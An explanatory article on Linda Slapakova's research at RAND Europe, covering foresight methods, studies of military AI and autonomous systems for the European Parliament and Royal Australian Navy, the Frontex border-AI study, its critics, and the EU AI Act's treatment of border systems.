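# Linda Slapakova's work at RAND Europe on military AI and the governance of emerging technology

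## Slapakova's career and how RAND Europe studies are made

Linda (Lin) Slapakova is a Research Leader at RAND Europe, the not-for-profit European arm of the American policy research institute RAND. She leads its research on the defence workforce and the armed forces community, which includes serving personnel, veterans and the families of both. Before that became her main subject, she spent several years co-writing studies of artificial intelligence (AI) and other new technologies for clients that included the EU's border agency Frontex, the European Parliament and the Royal Australian Navy. Those studies contain her work on military AI and on how governments deal with technologies that change faster than the rules governing them.

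### From peacekeeping research to the defence workforce

Slapakova came to AI from the study of conflict and institutions rather than from engineering. Her speaker biography for a September 2025 panel at DSEI, the London defence trade show, lists a B.A. in International Affairs from the Brussels School of Governance and an M.Phil. in International Relations from Oxford. Before joining RAND, she researched peacekeeping, conflict resolution and counter-terrorism for several bodies in Brussels and the UK, including the Centre for European Policy Studies, the Institute for Economics and Peace and the Crime Terror Nexus Project.

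Her job at RAND Europe has changed since then, but Encompass' *Linda Slapakova*, her author page at an online magazine on European affairs, still lists her as an analyst with RAND Europe and its Centre for Futures and Foresight Studies. "Analyst in technology futures" was a fair description of her around 2021, when she wrote for the magazine, but it is now out of date. The Centre helps governments, policy organisations and companies adapt to uncertainty, with methods that range from wargames to forecasting exercises (RAND Europe, 2025). CSaP's *Erik Silfversten*, a profile at Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy, names Silfversten as head of the RAND Europe centre. He was also first author of the Frontex study.

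FiMT-RC's *Research Community*, a directory of people who study military life, lists Slapakova as a Senior Analyst who already leads the work on the defence workforce. It also calls her a "primarily qualitative researcher" with interests in military sociology, meaning she works mostly from interviews and documents and less from statistics. By September 2025 she was Research Leader and joined a panel at the DSEI trade show on the talent and skills that the defence sector needs. DSEI says she has led research for bodies including the UK Ministry of Defence, its science laboratory, the Office for Veterans' Affairs and the Forces in Mind Trust. She also supported the Haythornthwaite Review, an inquiry into what makes people join the British forces and stay in them.

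Slapakova's most recent known work is a project on the Armed Forces Covenant in Northern Ireland. Cobseo's *New project to strengthen understanding of the Armed Forces Covenant*, an announcement from the confederation of British service charities, quotes her as Research Leader on the 18-month project, for which the Forces in Mind Trust has awarded £216,775 to RAND Europe and two partners. The Covenant is a national promise that nobody should be disadvantaged by military service, and earlier research on its delivery rarely covered Northern Ireland. The announcement is undated, but RAND Europe lists the project under October 2026. The same list includes an analysis of survey data on veterans under November 2026, but it names no team, so there is no basis for crediting that analysis to her.

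### What she has published

RAND's *Linda Slapakova*, her publication list as it stood in July 2026, has 37 entries. Sorted by title, they fall out roughly like this:

| Year | Technology | Armed forces personnel, veterans and families | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 2021 | 7 | 0 | 1 |
| 2022 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 2023 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 2024 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 2025 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| 2026 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

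The technology column includes work on criminal uses of the cryptocurrency Zcash, on anti-satellite weapons, on human rights in the digital age and on the future uses of space. It also includes *Innovative technologies shaping the 2040 battlefield* (Pataki, 2021), which covers six clusters of technology. Some titles could fit in two columns. For example, one of the Australian Navy reports counts as technology here because it covers human-machine teaming, in which people and autonomous systems share a task, but it also covers the future workforce, which is a personnel topic.

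One study can account for several entries, since a project often yields a full report, a summary and a spin-off paper. Even so, the shift away from technology is clear. Of the 16 entries up to 2022, 13 concern technology, while none of the 12 from 2025 and 2026 do. The two from 2024 both concern the future information environment, meaning the people, media and systems through which information spreads.

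Slapakova's shift toward research on veterans probably began earlier than her publication list suggests, because studies take a long time to reach print. In February 2023, the Forces in Mind Trust awarded £500,000 over two years for an earlier Covenant study covering England, Scotland and Wales, according to RAND Europe's *Funding awarded to examine delivery of the Armed Forces Covenant* (2023). *Local approaches to Armed Forces Covenant delivery and wider support* by Bryan, Slapakova and colleagues (2025) summarised the results in October 2025. Some of the papers on technology and some of the groundwork on veterans must have overlapped at RAND Europe.

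### How a commissioned study works

Nearly everything on that list is research done for clients. RAND Europe works for governments, charities, foundations and companies from offices in Cambridge, Brussels and The Hague. The client asks a question and funds the study, and RAND Europe promises an independent analysis that is fitted to the client's needs and done in "close collaboration". Independence conflicts slightly with working so closely to a client's needs, and how a given study handles that conflict matters more than the promise.

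Frontex commissioned its study of AI for border security in 2019, according to *Study on AI-Based Capabilities for Border Security*, a notice in the European criminal law journal eucrim. Silfversten, Huxtable and colleagues (2021) described the objective in *Artificial Intelligence-based Capabilities for the European Border and Coast Guard* as exploring how border guards could "maximise the opportunity provided by AI". Frontex centred the study on how border guards could use AI, rather than on whether they should use it at all. The team still wrote about barriers and requirements, but within a brief that it had not drawn up.

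RAND Europe's *How AI can support the European Border and Coast Guard* describes how the researchers first built case studies from interviews and documents and searched for new developments. They then held a workshop using STREAM (Systematic Technology Reconnaissance, Evaluation and Adoption Method), a RAND procedure in which experts compare technologies by their likely impact and how feasible they are to adopt. Finally, the team drew up plans for moving from current capabilities to the desired ones. The scores in such a workshop are expert judgements, not results from testing the technologies.

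The German transparency site FragDenStaat (2021) hosts a request for documents and Frontex's reply, which give the dates of the study's later stages. RAND delivered an interim report on 17 July 2020 and the final report, with an executive summary, on 11 September. As the client, Frontex decided when outsiders could read the study. It published the study on its own website on 26 March 2021, more than six months after the final report was delivered, which is a long time in this field.

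A more recent study better shows who contributes besides the research team. Greenwich Hospital, a Crown body that has supported the Royal Navy community since 1694, wanted to know how large that community would be up to 2040, what support it needed, and how to respond. Four researchers wrote the resulting report, *Meeting the Needs of the Royal Navy and Royal Marines Community* by Slapakova, Galley and colleagues (2026). They surveyed and interviewed serving and former personnel and partners. An advisory group gave feedback, people from naval welfare bodies took part in workshops, and two reviewers, named in the preface, checked the outputs for quality. In the preface, the researchers also thank three people at Greenwich Hospital for supporting the study "from its inception". Greenwich Hospital, as the client, holds the copyright, but the researchers state that they are solely responsible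 for the content.

RAND's *Standards for High-Quality and Objective Research and Analysis* (2022) sets six standards: engagement, inclusion, relevance, rigour, transparency and legitimacy. RAND applies them when a project starts, while it is running and when the text is reviewed. RAND's *Research Integrity* adds rules on conflicts of interest and a duty to disclose who paid for published research. RAND checks its own work under these rules, and outsiders cannot see what a reviewer objected to. Internal review also can't fix a question that the client framed too narrowly. Disclosure gives outsiders some basis for judging a study. The Royal Navy study, for example, names its funder, has a section on the limits of its methods and sets out its forecasting method in an annex.

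RAND also states on its publications, such as *Forecasting the support needs of the veteran community in Great Britain* by Galley and Slapakova (2026), that they do not necessarily reflect the opinions of clients and sponsors. A recommendation to Frontex or a navy is therefore not that client's policy and does not commit it to act. Finding out whether a client acted on a study requires looking at what it did afterward.

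### Who gets the credit for a finding

The Frontex report has five authors, with Slapakova listed third. The 2025 Covenant summary has eight, including Meri Mayhew, whose consultancy was a partner in the project. These lists don't show who wrote which chapter, who argued for a recommendation or who lost the argument. The order of names may hint at who did the most, but it is weak evidence of anything else.

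Findings in a joint study therefore belong to the team, and only what Slapakova has published under her name alone or said on the record can fairly be treated as her own view.

That leaves rather little, and the clearest case is Slapakova's commentary *How the EU can overcome barriers to using Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which she wrote for Encompass under her name alone. RAND's 2021 copy is labelled "Commentary", which distinguishes it from the research reports. She opens with the findings of a "recent RAND Europe report", so some care is still needed to separate the Frontex team's results from her own argument, which builds on them.

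Her remarks in press releases count too, though she seldom expresses much opinion in them. She described the Northern Ireland project's purpose to Cobseo in the first person plural, saying the partners would build "the first dedicated evidence base" on how the Covenant works there.

### Foresight and its vocabulary

Her technology studies, and some of her later ones, lean on a set of methods with names that sound vaguer than they are.

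An emerging technology is still developing quickly, and its uses and effects are uncertain. AI, autonomous robots and biotechnology are the usual examples. *What Is an Emerging Technology?* (2015), a review of research on innovation, lists five attributes: radical novelty, relatively fast growth, coherence, prominent impact, and uncertainty and ambiguity. Coherence means that the technology has lasted long enough to be recognisable as one technology rather than a set of separate experiments. Uncertainty and ambiguity make it hard to advise governments, because if the main effects still lie in the future, there is no long record from which to project them.

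The usual response is foresight, a structured study of several possible futures that people use to prepare decisions rather than predict one outcome. The European Commission's *Competence Centre on Foresight* describes it as exploring "long-term futures" and creating shared visions for policy. The British government's science office, GO-Science, contrasts foresight with forecasting more sharply in *The Futures Toolkit* (2024). A forecasting model extends historical trends based on a fixed view of how the whole system operates. This can work well for a while, but over longer periods the system itself changes and the model becomes less reliable.

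Four more terms come up repeatedly, and the first three follow GO-Science's usage closely:

- Horizon scanning is a systematic search for early signs of change that may matter later. A faint sign of this kind, whose meaning is still open, is a weak signal.
- Scenarios are stories about a range of possible futures, told in enough detail that people can work out what each would mean for them. Four is a common number.
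- Policy stress-testing means trying a policy against each scenario to see where it holds up and where it breaks.
- A technology roadmap is a sequence of steps from an organisation's present capability to a desired one. The Frontex study did this for nine areas of technology.

In an invented example, a coastguard's scanning team reads that two hull-cleaning firms in one port have begun to use small underwater robots, each cheaper than a family car. The report matters little on its own, but the team logs it because a smuggler could use the same robot to attach a package to a ship's hull below the waterline, and because a trade magazine reports that prices are falling.

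Next the team writes four scenarios set ten years ahead. In the first, the robots are cheap and widespread. In the second, they are cheap, but a run of accidents has turned the public against them. In the third, ports have installed sonar that spots them easily. In the fourth, prices never fell and only specialists own one. The team then tests two policies, a ban and a register of owners, in each scenario. The ban does damage wherever honest firms have come to rely on the robots. The register helps in the first two scenarios and adds a little in the third, but in the fourth it creates paperwork with no benefit. So the team gives the minister the option of drafting the register now and bringing it in only if sales pass a set number. A roadmap would put the practical steps in order, starting with a trial in one port.

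The scenarios are hard to judge afterwards because they were not predictions. If sales never take off, the scenarios were not wrong, since one of them covered that outcome. GO-Science concedes that it is hard to prove afterwards that futures work led to a better decision. It attributes the benefit to decision-makers taking part in the process rather than just receiving a report at the end. Outsiders can still check whether a study missed an important development or gave advice that no client could use.

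Slapakova kept using these methods when her subject changed. Her 2026 list includes a foresight study, which offers future scenarios for mental health in the armed forces community, and a forecasting study on veterans for the Royal British Legion. In the veterans study, Galley and Slapakova project numbers to 2045 on the stated assumption that historical trends persist.

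## Military AI and autonomous systems in Europe and Australia

In 2021, RAND Europe completed *Innovative technologies shaping the 2040 battlefield*, a foresight study of how new technologies might change war by 2040. The European Parliament's Panel for the Future of Science and Technology (STOA) commissioned it at the request of the subcommittee on security and defence. As with the Frontex study, its conclusions are those of a team that included Slapakova.

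### The 2040 battlefield

The team sorted the technologies into six clusters:

- AI, machine learning and big data
- advanced robotics and autonomous systems
- biotechnology
- "technologies for the delivery of novel effect", a label that usually covers weapons such as lasers and hypersonic missiles
- satellites and other space technology
- human-machine interfaces, meaning the ways people control machines and get information from them

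AI and autonomous systems overlap a good deal, but they differ. Military AI is often just software that finds patterns, such as a program that picks out tanks in satellite photographs, and it may not control any machine. An autonomous system is a machine that carries out at least part of a task without a person steering it. Many military drones aren't autonomous, because a pilot on the ground flies them from start to finish.

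Both depend on data. Pataki, who summarised the study for the Parliament, describes access to data and control over it as a key enabler across all six clusters. A force can have access to data without controlling it. For example, a navy that wants software to recognise mines on sonar needs many sonar images with the mines already labelled. If a contractor owns the images, the navy can use the software but may struggle to retrain it or change supplier. New sensors also collect more data, so a force that starts ahead may well pull further ahead.

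The team warned against assessing the technologies one at a time, since their effects depend on how they combine and on what adversaries do with them. EU countries also differ in their budgets, access to technology, and strategic thinking, so two member states that buy the same drone could end up with quite different capabilities.

The study also covers sub-threshold activity, meaning hostile acts, such as disinformation or sabotage, that a state keeps below the level of armed conflict. The team wanted governments to pay as much attention to technology's effects in such activity as in open war, and expected the boundary between the two to blur. For example, an underwater robot that maps the seabed in peacetime can also locate a cable for someone to cut, and the victim may be unable to prove who sent the robot.

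### Advice to the Parliament

The team offered the EU and its member states three sets of policy options. The first is to keep investing in a broad range of military capabilities, because new technology may make existing equipment obsolete and create a need for new skills. It also includes efforts to hold European societies and alliances together against hostile activity below the threshold of armed conflict.

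The second is to make armed forces and the rules that govern them more agile, so that they can adopt new technology and deal with the vulnerabilities it brings. Some of those rules are deliberately left to individual countries. The EU's AI Act, for instance, excludes systems used only for military purposes.

The third is to fund research and innovation and work more closely with industry. Private companies, many of them outside the traditional defence sector, now drive much of the research in these fields. They sell their products around the world, and governments control neither the pace of development nor who else buys them.

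The advice on industry has held up best, because it identifies a specific change in who develops military technology. The advice on capabilities is the weakest of the three. A defence ministry with a fixed budget needs to know what to buy less of, and "a broad range" doesn't help with that. The team also wanted governments to concentrate investment on the technologies most relevant to Europe, which is more useful but in tension with the call for a broad range. The weakness is partly excusable because STOA, a parliamentary panel that doesn't buy weapons, asked for options.

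### Does organisation matter more than technology?

The study's central claim is that technological change alone is unlikely to fundamentally alter battlefield dynamics. The team put more weight on how armed forces adapt, including their culture and strategic thinking, and on wider social and economic conditions. It also expected human factors to stay important and war to stay unpredictable.

Taken literally, the claim is nearly impossible to refute, because somebody always has to pay for a military technology, train people to use it and decide what it is for. The claim is worth arguing about only if it means something stronger, perhaps that forces with the same equipment will get very different results from it, or that fighting will look broadly familiar until armies reorganise. Later evidence provides at least a rough test of both.

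The European Defence Agency (2023), which helps EU governments plan and develop military capabilities together, published its own assessment of the period beyond 2040 two years after the STOA study. It identified seven main trends. One is the adaptability of armed forces, meaning their ability to combine old and new ways of thinking so that existing equipment can work alongside new technology. This is close to the RAND team's point but narrower. The other trends include heavier reliance on space, near real-time awareness of a situation, and better connections between forces on land, at sea, in the air and elsewhere.

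But the European Defence Agency also expected emerging and disruptive technologies to play "a primary role" in shaping military requirements for 2040, and it examined nine of them. The Spanish state-owned consultancy Isdefe wrote the agency's longer analysis behind the assessment, *Enhancing EU military capabilities beyond 2040*, which goes further and calls technological supremacy "a strategic necessity". The difference in emphasis is partly because the agency was helping ministers set priorities for new capabilities, an exercise that naturally gives equipment a large place. Both documents are expert judgements about the future, so agreement between them would prove little.

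*War and the Modern Battlefield* (Jones and Daniels, 2025) collects lessons from Ukraine and the Middle East for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute. According to a passage reproduced by The Republic of Agora (2025), Ukraine had a few hundred drones at the start of the war, then deployed thousands, then tens of thousands, and by 2025 was making millions a year. Russia did the same. Drones filled the skies until vehicles could hardly move on the ground. The passage describes the growth in drone warfare as "a change in quantity that became a change in quality". It also reports that Russia's Black Sea Fleet lost more than 30 per cent of its strength.

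This looks very much like a fundamental shift in battlefield dynamics, and it came within about four years of the STOA study rather than twenty. It affected both armies, though they were organised differently. Anyone who expected slow change because of the study's central claim would have been badly surprised.

Still, the same history partly supports the RAND team. Drones first appeared at the end of the First World War and saw their first major use in Lebanon in 1982, so the basic idea was decades old before the war in Ukraine. That war mostly changed the number of drones and how soldiers used them, which took factories, money and commanders willing to experiment. Russia's rapid imitation also fits the team's warning that a technology's effects depend on how adversaries adopt it. The study correctly identified what governs adoption but understated the effects of rapid adoption.

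Researchers at HCSS, a strategic studies institute in The Hague, examined which lessons from Ukraine would carry over to NATO's land forces. They identified four developments of lasting significance. Three depend heavily on technology: a battlefield on which it is hard to hide, AI that merges intelligence from many sources, and large numbers of precise strikes by drones and other cheap weapons. The fourth is the continuing importance of leadership and organisational quality. The researchers cautioned that not every lesson will transfer to other wars.

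In May 2024, more than two years into the full-scale war in Ukraine, another RAND team published *Understanding How to Scale and Accelerate the Adoption of Robotic and Autonomous Systems* (Wyatt, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024). It found no documented large-scale deployment of weapons that were unequivocally both robotic and functionally autonomous. The early drone revolution in Ukraine is therefore better evidence about cheap, remotely piloted machines in huge numbers than about autonomy. The merging of intelligence is a better example of AI in the war, and there an officer still has to receive the machine's output, believe it and be able to act on it in time. Organisation probably matters more for that kind of AI than for a drone that destroys a truck.

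In March 2024, the UK Ministry of Defence's AI unit and the Foreign Office commissioned a short study from RAND Europe on the strategic risks and opportunities of military AI, and on how Britain could work with other countries on them. RAND does not list the study among Slapakova's publications.

### The Royal Australian Navy reports

Slapakova's other large project on military technology was for the Royal Australian Navy, which was already committed to adopting it. The navy groups robotics, autonomous systems and AI under the label RAS-AI. According to Asian Military Review's *RAN Melds Unmanned Systems Into New Model Navy*, it issued a RAS-AI strategy in October 2020 and intended these systems to enhance crewed ships rather than replace them.

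RAND published four reports for the Royal Australian Navy. The first, subtitled *Building an Evidence Base* (2021), supported the strategy. The other three, published in 2022, supported the campaign plan that followed, with one each on emerging missions and technology trends, human-machine teaming and the future workforce, and innovation. Slapakova is first author of the missions report, *Supporting the Royal Australian Navy's campaign plan for robotics and autonomous systems*, which she wrote with Paola Fusaro, James Black and Peter Dortmans. At 19 pages, it is closer to a briefing than a full-scale study. Two of the three 2022 subjects, workforce and innovation, concern the organisation at least as much as the machines.

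The Royal Australian Navy's *RAS-AI Strategy 2040* has a similar emphasis. It sets out four lines of effort (People, Discover, Develop and Deliver) and discusses how the workforce must change and how the Navy can be confident that the systems are safe to rely on. Vice Admiral Michael Noonan, then Chief of Navy, wrote of the Navy's people that "we must design systems with them at the centre". The strategy also warns that equipment designed for other forces may not suit Australia's seas and distances.

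The Royal Australian Navy's *RAS AI Campaign Plan 2025* turns the strategy into a nearer-term programme. Like one of the RAND reports, it covers the future workforce and human-machine teaming. Rear Admiral Peter Quinn, the Navy's head of capability, launched the plan in May 2022 at Autonomous Warrior, an exercise for testing uncrewed systems, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *Navy tests autonomous technologies* (2022). Quinn said the Navy could potentially buy autonomous systems faster than conventional ships. The plan links the work to AUKUS, the 2021 security partnership between Australia, the UK and the US, which includes cooperation on AI and undersea technology.

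None of this shows that RAND's advice changed what the Navy did. The strategy came out before RAND's first report. The campaign plan came out in the same year as the three later reports, and clients often see findings well before the public does, so publication dates don't show who influenced whom. The Navy also chose the questions, so a RAND report and a Navy plan may both cover the future workforce because the Navy already cared about the subject.

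### Human-machine teaming and the survey ships

In human-machine teaming, people and machines can divide the work in different ways. A sailor might steer one underwater robot by remote control, or give six robots a search area each, watch their progress on a screen, and step in when something looks wrong. The second arrangement needs far fewer people per robot but requires more judgement from each person. The supervisor has to decide how far to trust the robots, because checking everything loses the time they were supposed to save, and trusting them too much means missing serious errors.

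Hydrography, the measurement and charting of the sea and seabed, is a practical example of this in naval work. The Forge, an Australian Department of Defence site for military education, hosts a thesis on the subject that is current to October 2025. The thesis is separate from the RAND project, and its author once led a survey team that prepared for beach landings in Aceh after the 2004 tsunami.

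Australia is responsible for charting more than an eighth of the world's surface. Merchant ships rely on the charts, and the Navy needs accurate and recent data to land troops, hunt submarines and clear mines.

For a long time, crews collected that data almost entirely by hand. A sailor lowered a weighted rope over the side and called "fix" when they felt it touch the bottom. A second person recorded the boat's position and a third wrote down the exact time, so that someone could later correct the depth for the tide. Echo sounders and satellite positioning made this much faster, but it still took ships and crews. The Navy's two larger survey ships each carried 47 to 57 people and its four smaller ones each carried 13 to 16, for a total of 146 to 178.

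Autonomous boats and underwater vehicles could collect much of the survey data. Several could work at once, stay out for long periods, and enter waters where the Navy would not want to risk a crew. Machine learning could then clean the data, flag anomalies and perhaps draw parts of the chart. The vehicles would still need a ship or shore base to launch from, and people to protect and maintain them. The old survey ships carried that support with them, so comparing crew sizes alone understates the number of people the autonomous vehicles would need.

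Surveyors would spend less time taking measurements and more time planning robot missions, supervising them remotely, judging whether the software's output is right and keeping complicated systems running. The thesis describes this as a change of professional identity, from mariner to technologist. Besides retraining surveyors, the Navy would need to create career paths that reward technical mastery, and to recruit and keep people with those skills. Surveyors would still need basic navigation and boat-handling skills, since small survey teams sometimes have to deploy on their own.

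The Australian government later cancelled SEA 1905, a Navy project to buy autonomous systems for surveying and mine clearance, because of competing demands on funding. By June 2023, the Navy had retired all four of its smaller survey vessels, a step it had linked to the new systems. It retired one of the two larger ships in August 2024, leaving one dedicated survey ship. Small deployable teams now do the military surveys, and commercial contractors do much of the national charting.

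The workforce changed before the technology meant to justify the change arrived. The case fits the STOA study only in part. Budget pressure stopped SEA 1905, not a lack of suitable machines or a conservative naval culture. The RAND team had listed cost among the barriers that would make adoption differ between EU countries, but cost is easy to underrate because it is a less interesting explanation than strategic mindset.

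### A few expensive machines or many cheap ones

Australia has gone ahead with other systems. The Parliament of Australia's *Uncrewed/Autonomous Systems and their integration into the Joint Force* describes two of the largest. The MQ-4C Triton is a long-endurance patrol aircraft that a crew flies remotely. The approved budget for four is A$2.45 billion, which averages about A$610 million per aircraft. The Ghost Shark is an autonomous submarine for surveillance and strikes, which the Navy developed with the Australian branch of Anduril, an American defence company. After Anduril delivered three prototypes, the government announced more than A$1 billion in further funding.

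The Ghost Shark project matches the Navy's stated goals of autonomy, close work with industry, and a faster route from prototype to purchase. It is also the kind of partnership with a company from outside the traditional defence industry that the STOA study recommended to Europe.

Critics at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a Canberra think tank, think the overall approach is still too timid. *ADF autonomous warfare*, an article on ASPI's commentary site, The Strategist, faults the armed forces for being too cautious about experiments and for buying small numbers of sophisticated machines. It recommends adding many cheaper systems in all three services. *Aligning for advantage* (Davis, 2025), a longer ASPI report, calls for updated guidance, a shared concept of autonomous warfare for all the services, and faster buying. Both pieces come from ASPI, so they shouldn't count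 as independent findings.

The critics' complaint is close to the STOA study's central claim. Australia can buy cheap drones just as Ukraine can, but only Ukraine makes them by the million, and the critics blame habits and procedures for the difference. The comparison is unfair, because Ukraine is fighting for survival along a land front where a drone with a range of a few kilometres is useful every day. Australia is at peace, and any threat would probably come across a wide stretch of ocean, which small drones can't cross without a ship or aircraft to carry them. Australia's caution may be partly cultural, but its preference for large, long-range machines is also partly a sensible response to geography.

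## AI at the EU's borders and the EU's rules for AI

Border agencies buy many of the same things as navies, including drones, sensors and software that detects small boats, but they use them mostly to watch civilians, so the rights of the people being watched matter much more to the argument. Slapakova worked on the subject twice, first with the Frontex study team and then alone in a May 2021 commentary. The commentary came out less than four weeks after the European Commission proposed the law that became the EU's AI Act.

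### How the Frontex study compared technologies

In a 167-page final report, Silfversten and colleagues examined how border agencies already used AI, which new systems they might use and in which areas of their work, and what it would take to introduce them.

Through case studies and horizon scanning, the team found current or possible uses of AI in five border functions. ActuIA, a French news site on AI, summarises them with examples. Situation awareness includes surveillance towers and drones. Information management covers software that combines data and looks for patterns in it. Communication includes chatbots, and training includes simulated environments for border guards. The fifth function, detection, identification and authentication, covers passport gates, face recognition and software that spots threats.

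From this broad field the team took nine technology areas for closer study:

- automated border control, such as passport gates
- maritime domain awareness, or knowing which ships are where and what they are doing
- machine learning optimisation
- surveillance towers
- heterogeneous robotic systems, in which different kinds of robot work together
- small drones
- predictive asset maintenance, which forecasts when equipment will fail
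- object recognition, for example to find suspicious vehicles or cargo
- geospatial data analytics, the analysis of maps, satellite images and similar data

Uses of AI at the EU's borders have very different effects on people. Software that predicts when a patrol boat's engine will fail hardly affects anyone's rights, while a camera tower can track a family travelling on foot.

The team then compared the nine areas in its STREAM workshop, where experts judge impact and feasibility separately. This helps because a powerful technology may still be infeasible, for instance if nobody on the staff can run it.

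The results depend on which experts take part. Suppose ten experts rate the impact of passport gates on a scale of 1 to 5. Five run busy airports and give a 5, while five patrol land borders and give a 1. The average is 3, which suggests a moderate impact, though none of the experts holds that view. The average alone hides this split, but discussion at the workshop can reveal it.

Finally, the team drew up a roadmap for each area. It interviewed technology experts and border-security staff who would use the systems, held internal workshops and did desk research. Travellers and migrants do not appear in RAND Europe's account of the method.

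### What the experts concluded

At a typical automated border control gate, a machine reads the passport, a camera compares the traveller's face with the photograph stored in it, and the barrier opens if the two match. The team classed security gates as a "front-end" capability, which people use directly, unlike "back-end" software that works behind the scenes. At the workshop, the experts expected automated border control to bring at least a moderate improvement and saw no overwhelming obstacle to adopting it.

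The experts reached the same verdict on all nine areas. RAND Europe reports the result for the group as a whole and calls it an initial assessment, so it doesn't help a border agency decide whether to fund gates before drones. The verdicts may be the same because the team had already picked the promising areas, or because the experts were generous.

The report's broader conclusion is weaker. In a passage quoted by HSToday, an American news site on homeland security, the report states that AI "is generally believed to bring at least an incremental improvement" to border work. "Believed" is accurate, since the study did not time queues or count the travellers whom gates wrongly stopped.

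Most of the barriers the team found are ordinary for a public body buying new technology. Systems are expensive, need enough data to train on, and can be biased or open to cyberattack. Border staff often don't understand what AI can do, agencies lack skilled people, and companies from outside the EU dominate supply. But AI methods keep improving, interfaces are getting simpler, prices fall as products spread, the EU funds research, and the public is getting used to AI, all of which make adoption easier.

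The team also listed ethics, human rights and regulation among the barriers to adoption. That is a natural place for them in a study about adoption, but organisations try to overcome barriers, and a comparison of impact and feasibility has no other category for a good reason not to use a technology. If a surveillance tower would help guards turn away people with a right to seek asylum, this would count as an obstacle to acquiring towers, like their price.

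The team advised Frontex to work on three "baseline" gaps. The first is a gap in knowledge between the groups involved, such as developers and border guards. The second is in agencies' organisation, structure, culture and expertise. The third is a shortage of conclusive evidence from real operations, which weakens the workshop result because the experts had little field evidence on which to base their judgements.

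The study also outlines five possible roles for Frontex in shaping AI for border security, and the team suggested that the agency define which it could play. The choice is delicate because Frontex both buys such systems and informs the European Parliament, the Commission and the member states about them, so its interest in acquiring a system could bias its assessment.

### Slapakova's own argument

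The team finished its work on the study before the Commission published the EU's proposed law, so Slapakova drew the link between the two herself. In her commentary, which RAND republished, she describes three barriers to the use of AI.

The first problem is opaque and possibly biased algorithms, which make a system work less well and leave border guards and the public unsure how far to rely on it. The second is a shortage of skills in public bodies, which limits their ability even to recognise what AI could do for them. Her remedies range from basic awareness training to recruitment campaigns.

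The third barrier is limited evidence of how AI performs in the field, because organisations often test it in controlled environments. A face-matching gate that does well in a well-lit laboratory may do worse at a ferry port at night. Slapakova also saw an opportunity here for Frontex to steer research towards subjects such as trustworthy AI centred on human rights.

Slapakova acknowledges the criticism that AI at borders may undermine human rights and privacy safeguards, and she writes that "comprehensive risk assessments are needed". She thinks the new EU rules could encourage these assessments, which would ensure that new technology complies with the safeguards. That is a lot to expect of an assessment, because after it finds a problem, somebody must have the power to stop the project. She doesn't discuss who would have that power or what should happen to a system that fails.

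She hoped regulation would provide safeguards and also help organisations use AI well. She thought the EU's framework could do this by bringing together developers, agencies, policymakers and universities. Border agencies could contribute by sharing knowledge, coordinating with other users and encouraging innovation through technology demonstrations. Demonstrations do little to address her third barrier, though, because they usually take place under tightly controlled conditions.

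### The objection from Statewatch

In *Automating Authority*, a report for the London civil liberties group Statewatch, Jones and Lanneau (2025) argue that European border control already relies on violence and discrimination, and that AI will extend both. They expect marginalised and racialised people to suffer most of the harm, while the technology gives the system "a veneer of technical objectivity and fairness". They consider removing bias from AI inadequate because it leaves the underlying policies unchanged.

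Their clearest example is drones over the Mediterranean. Frontex uses them to spot boats leaving Libya and Tunisia, and the Libyan coastguard can then intercept the boats and take the passengers back to Libya, where many face abuse. Drones that found every boat, whoever was on board, would be more accurate but worse by Statewatch's standards, so bias in the software is hardly the issue. The same drones can also find a sinking boat in time for a rescue, so the outcome depends greatly on whom the operator calls.

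Slapakova and Statewatch could agree that inaccurate or biased systems are bad, and that agencies should study the risks before using a system. They disagree about whether some systems should be adopted at all. Her commentary discusses how to remove obstacles to AI while protecting rights. Statewatch wants it to be possible to reject a system, and it wants political and legal challenges to prevent uses such as assigning asylum seekers to detention centres by algorithm.

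Limited evidence makes the disagreement worse. If agencies learn too little from laboratory tests, the obvious next step is to test at real borders, which could produce better evidence but harm the people being tested on, who are in no position to object. Jones and Lanneau point to EU-funded surveillance trials in Greece, including technology to see through foliage in the Evros region, and warn that more surveillance there is likely to support illegal pushbacks of refugees.

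Jones and Lanneau also name RAND Europe among the firms that write policy studies on security AI for EU bodies. They think such studies mostly give an appearance of independence to plans that officials have nearly settled. They are open about being campaigners, and they overstate this point. They describe a study by RAND Europe and the consultancy EY that found law enforcement was "not a high priority in national AI strategies", an unflattering result for officials who wanted a shared data space for police AI. Their complaint about who gets interviewed is stronger, and it fits the way the Frontex team prepared its roadmaps.

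The Frontex study included human rights on its list. A different Frontex study, a 2022 forecast of biometric technology for travel up to 2040, drew harsher criticism. Biometric Update's *Frontex ignores rights impact in border biometrics forecast, paper claims* reports on a legal paper that faults the forecast for never considering fundamental rights or data protection.

### What the AI Act does at the border

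The AI Act regulates AI systems by risk. It bans a few practices, places duties on "high-risk" systems and requires less of the rest. Its list of high-risk uses includes four kinds of border system:

- polygraphs and similar tools
- systems that assess the risk a person poses on entering a country, including the risk of irregular migration
- systems for examining applications for asylum, visas or residence permits
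- systems that detect, recognise or identify people, except for the verification of travel documents

Some of the nine areas in the Frontex study include high-risk uses of AI, and others do not. Predictive maintenance is not on the high-risk list, but a surveillance tower with software that detects people looks high-risk. A passport gate that only checks whether the passport is genuine is not on the list either. If the gate also searches for the traveller's face on a watch list, it is identifying a person and is probably high-risk.

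Slapakova thought the rules could encourage assessments, but the Act goes further and makes them compulsory for public bodies that use high-risk systems in border control. Before first use, an agency must set out which groups the system is likely to affect, what harm it could do them and how the agency would respond. But the ten such assessments in an analysis cited by Jones and Lanneau differed sharply in length and completeness. Border agencies also register their high-risk systems in a part of the EU database that the public can't see, which won't do much to build the public trust that Slapakova wanted.

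The Act leaves border agencies largely free to decide whether to adopt a system. It bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools but allows it at borders. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees privacy in the EU's own institutions, has objected that the reason for the ban, an imbalance of power, applies to border control too. The Act's ban on predicting crime from a person's profile alone doesn't cover immigration control. Providers can also declare that a system on the Act's high-risk list is not high-risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task, unless it profiles people. Visa applicants and others outside the EU don't get the Act's protections, though they may have rights under other EU law.

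The Act's exclusion of military AI also covers defence and national security, and it depends on what the AI is used for, whoever uses it. The Act doesn't apply when a navy uses software to look for boats carrying saboteurs, but it can apply when a coastguard uses the same software to look for migrants. The national security exclusion is more contested. A police force might invoke it to monitor a protest, and the academic Plixavra Vogiatzoglou argues that it conflicts with the case law of the EU's Court of Justice.

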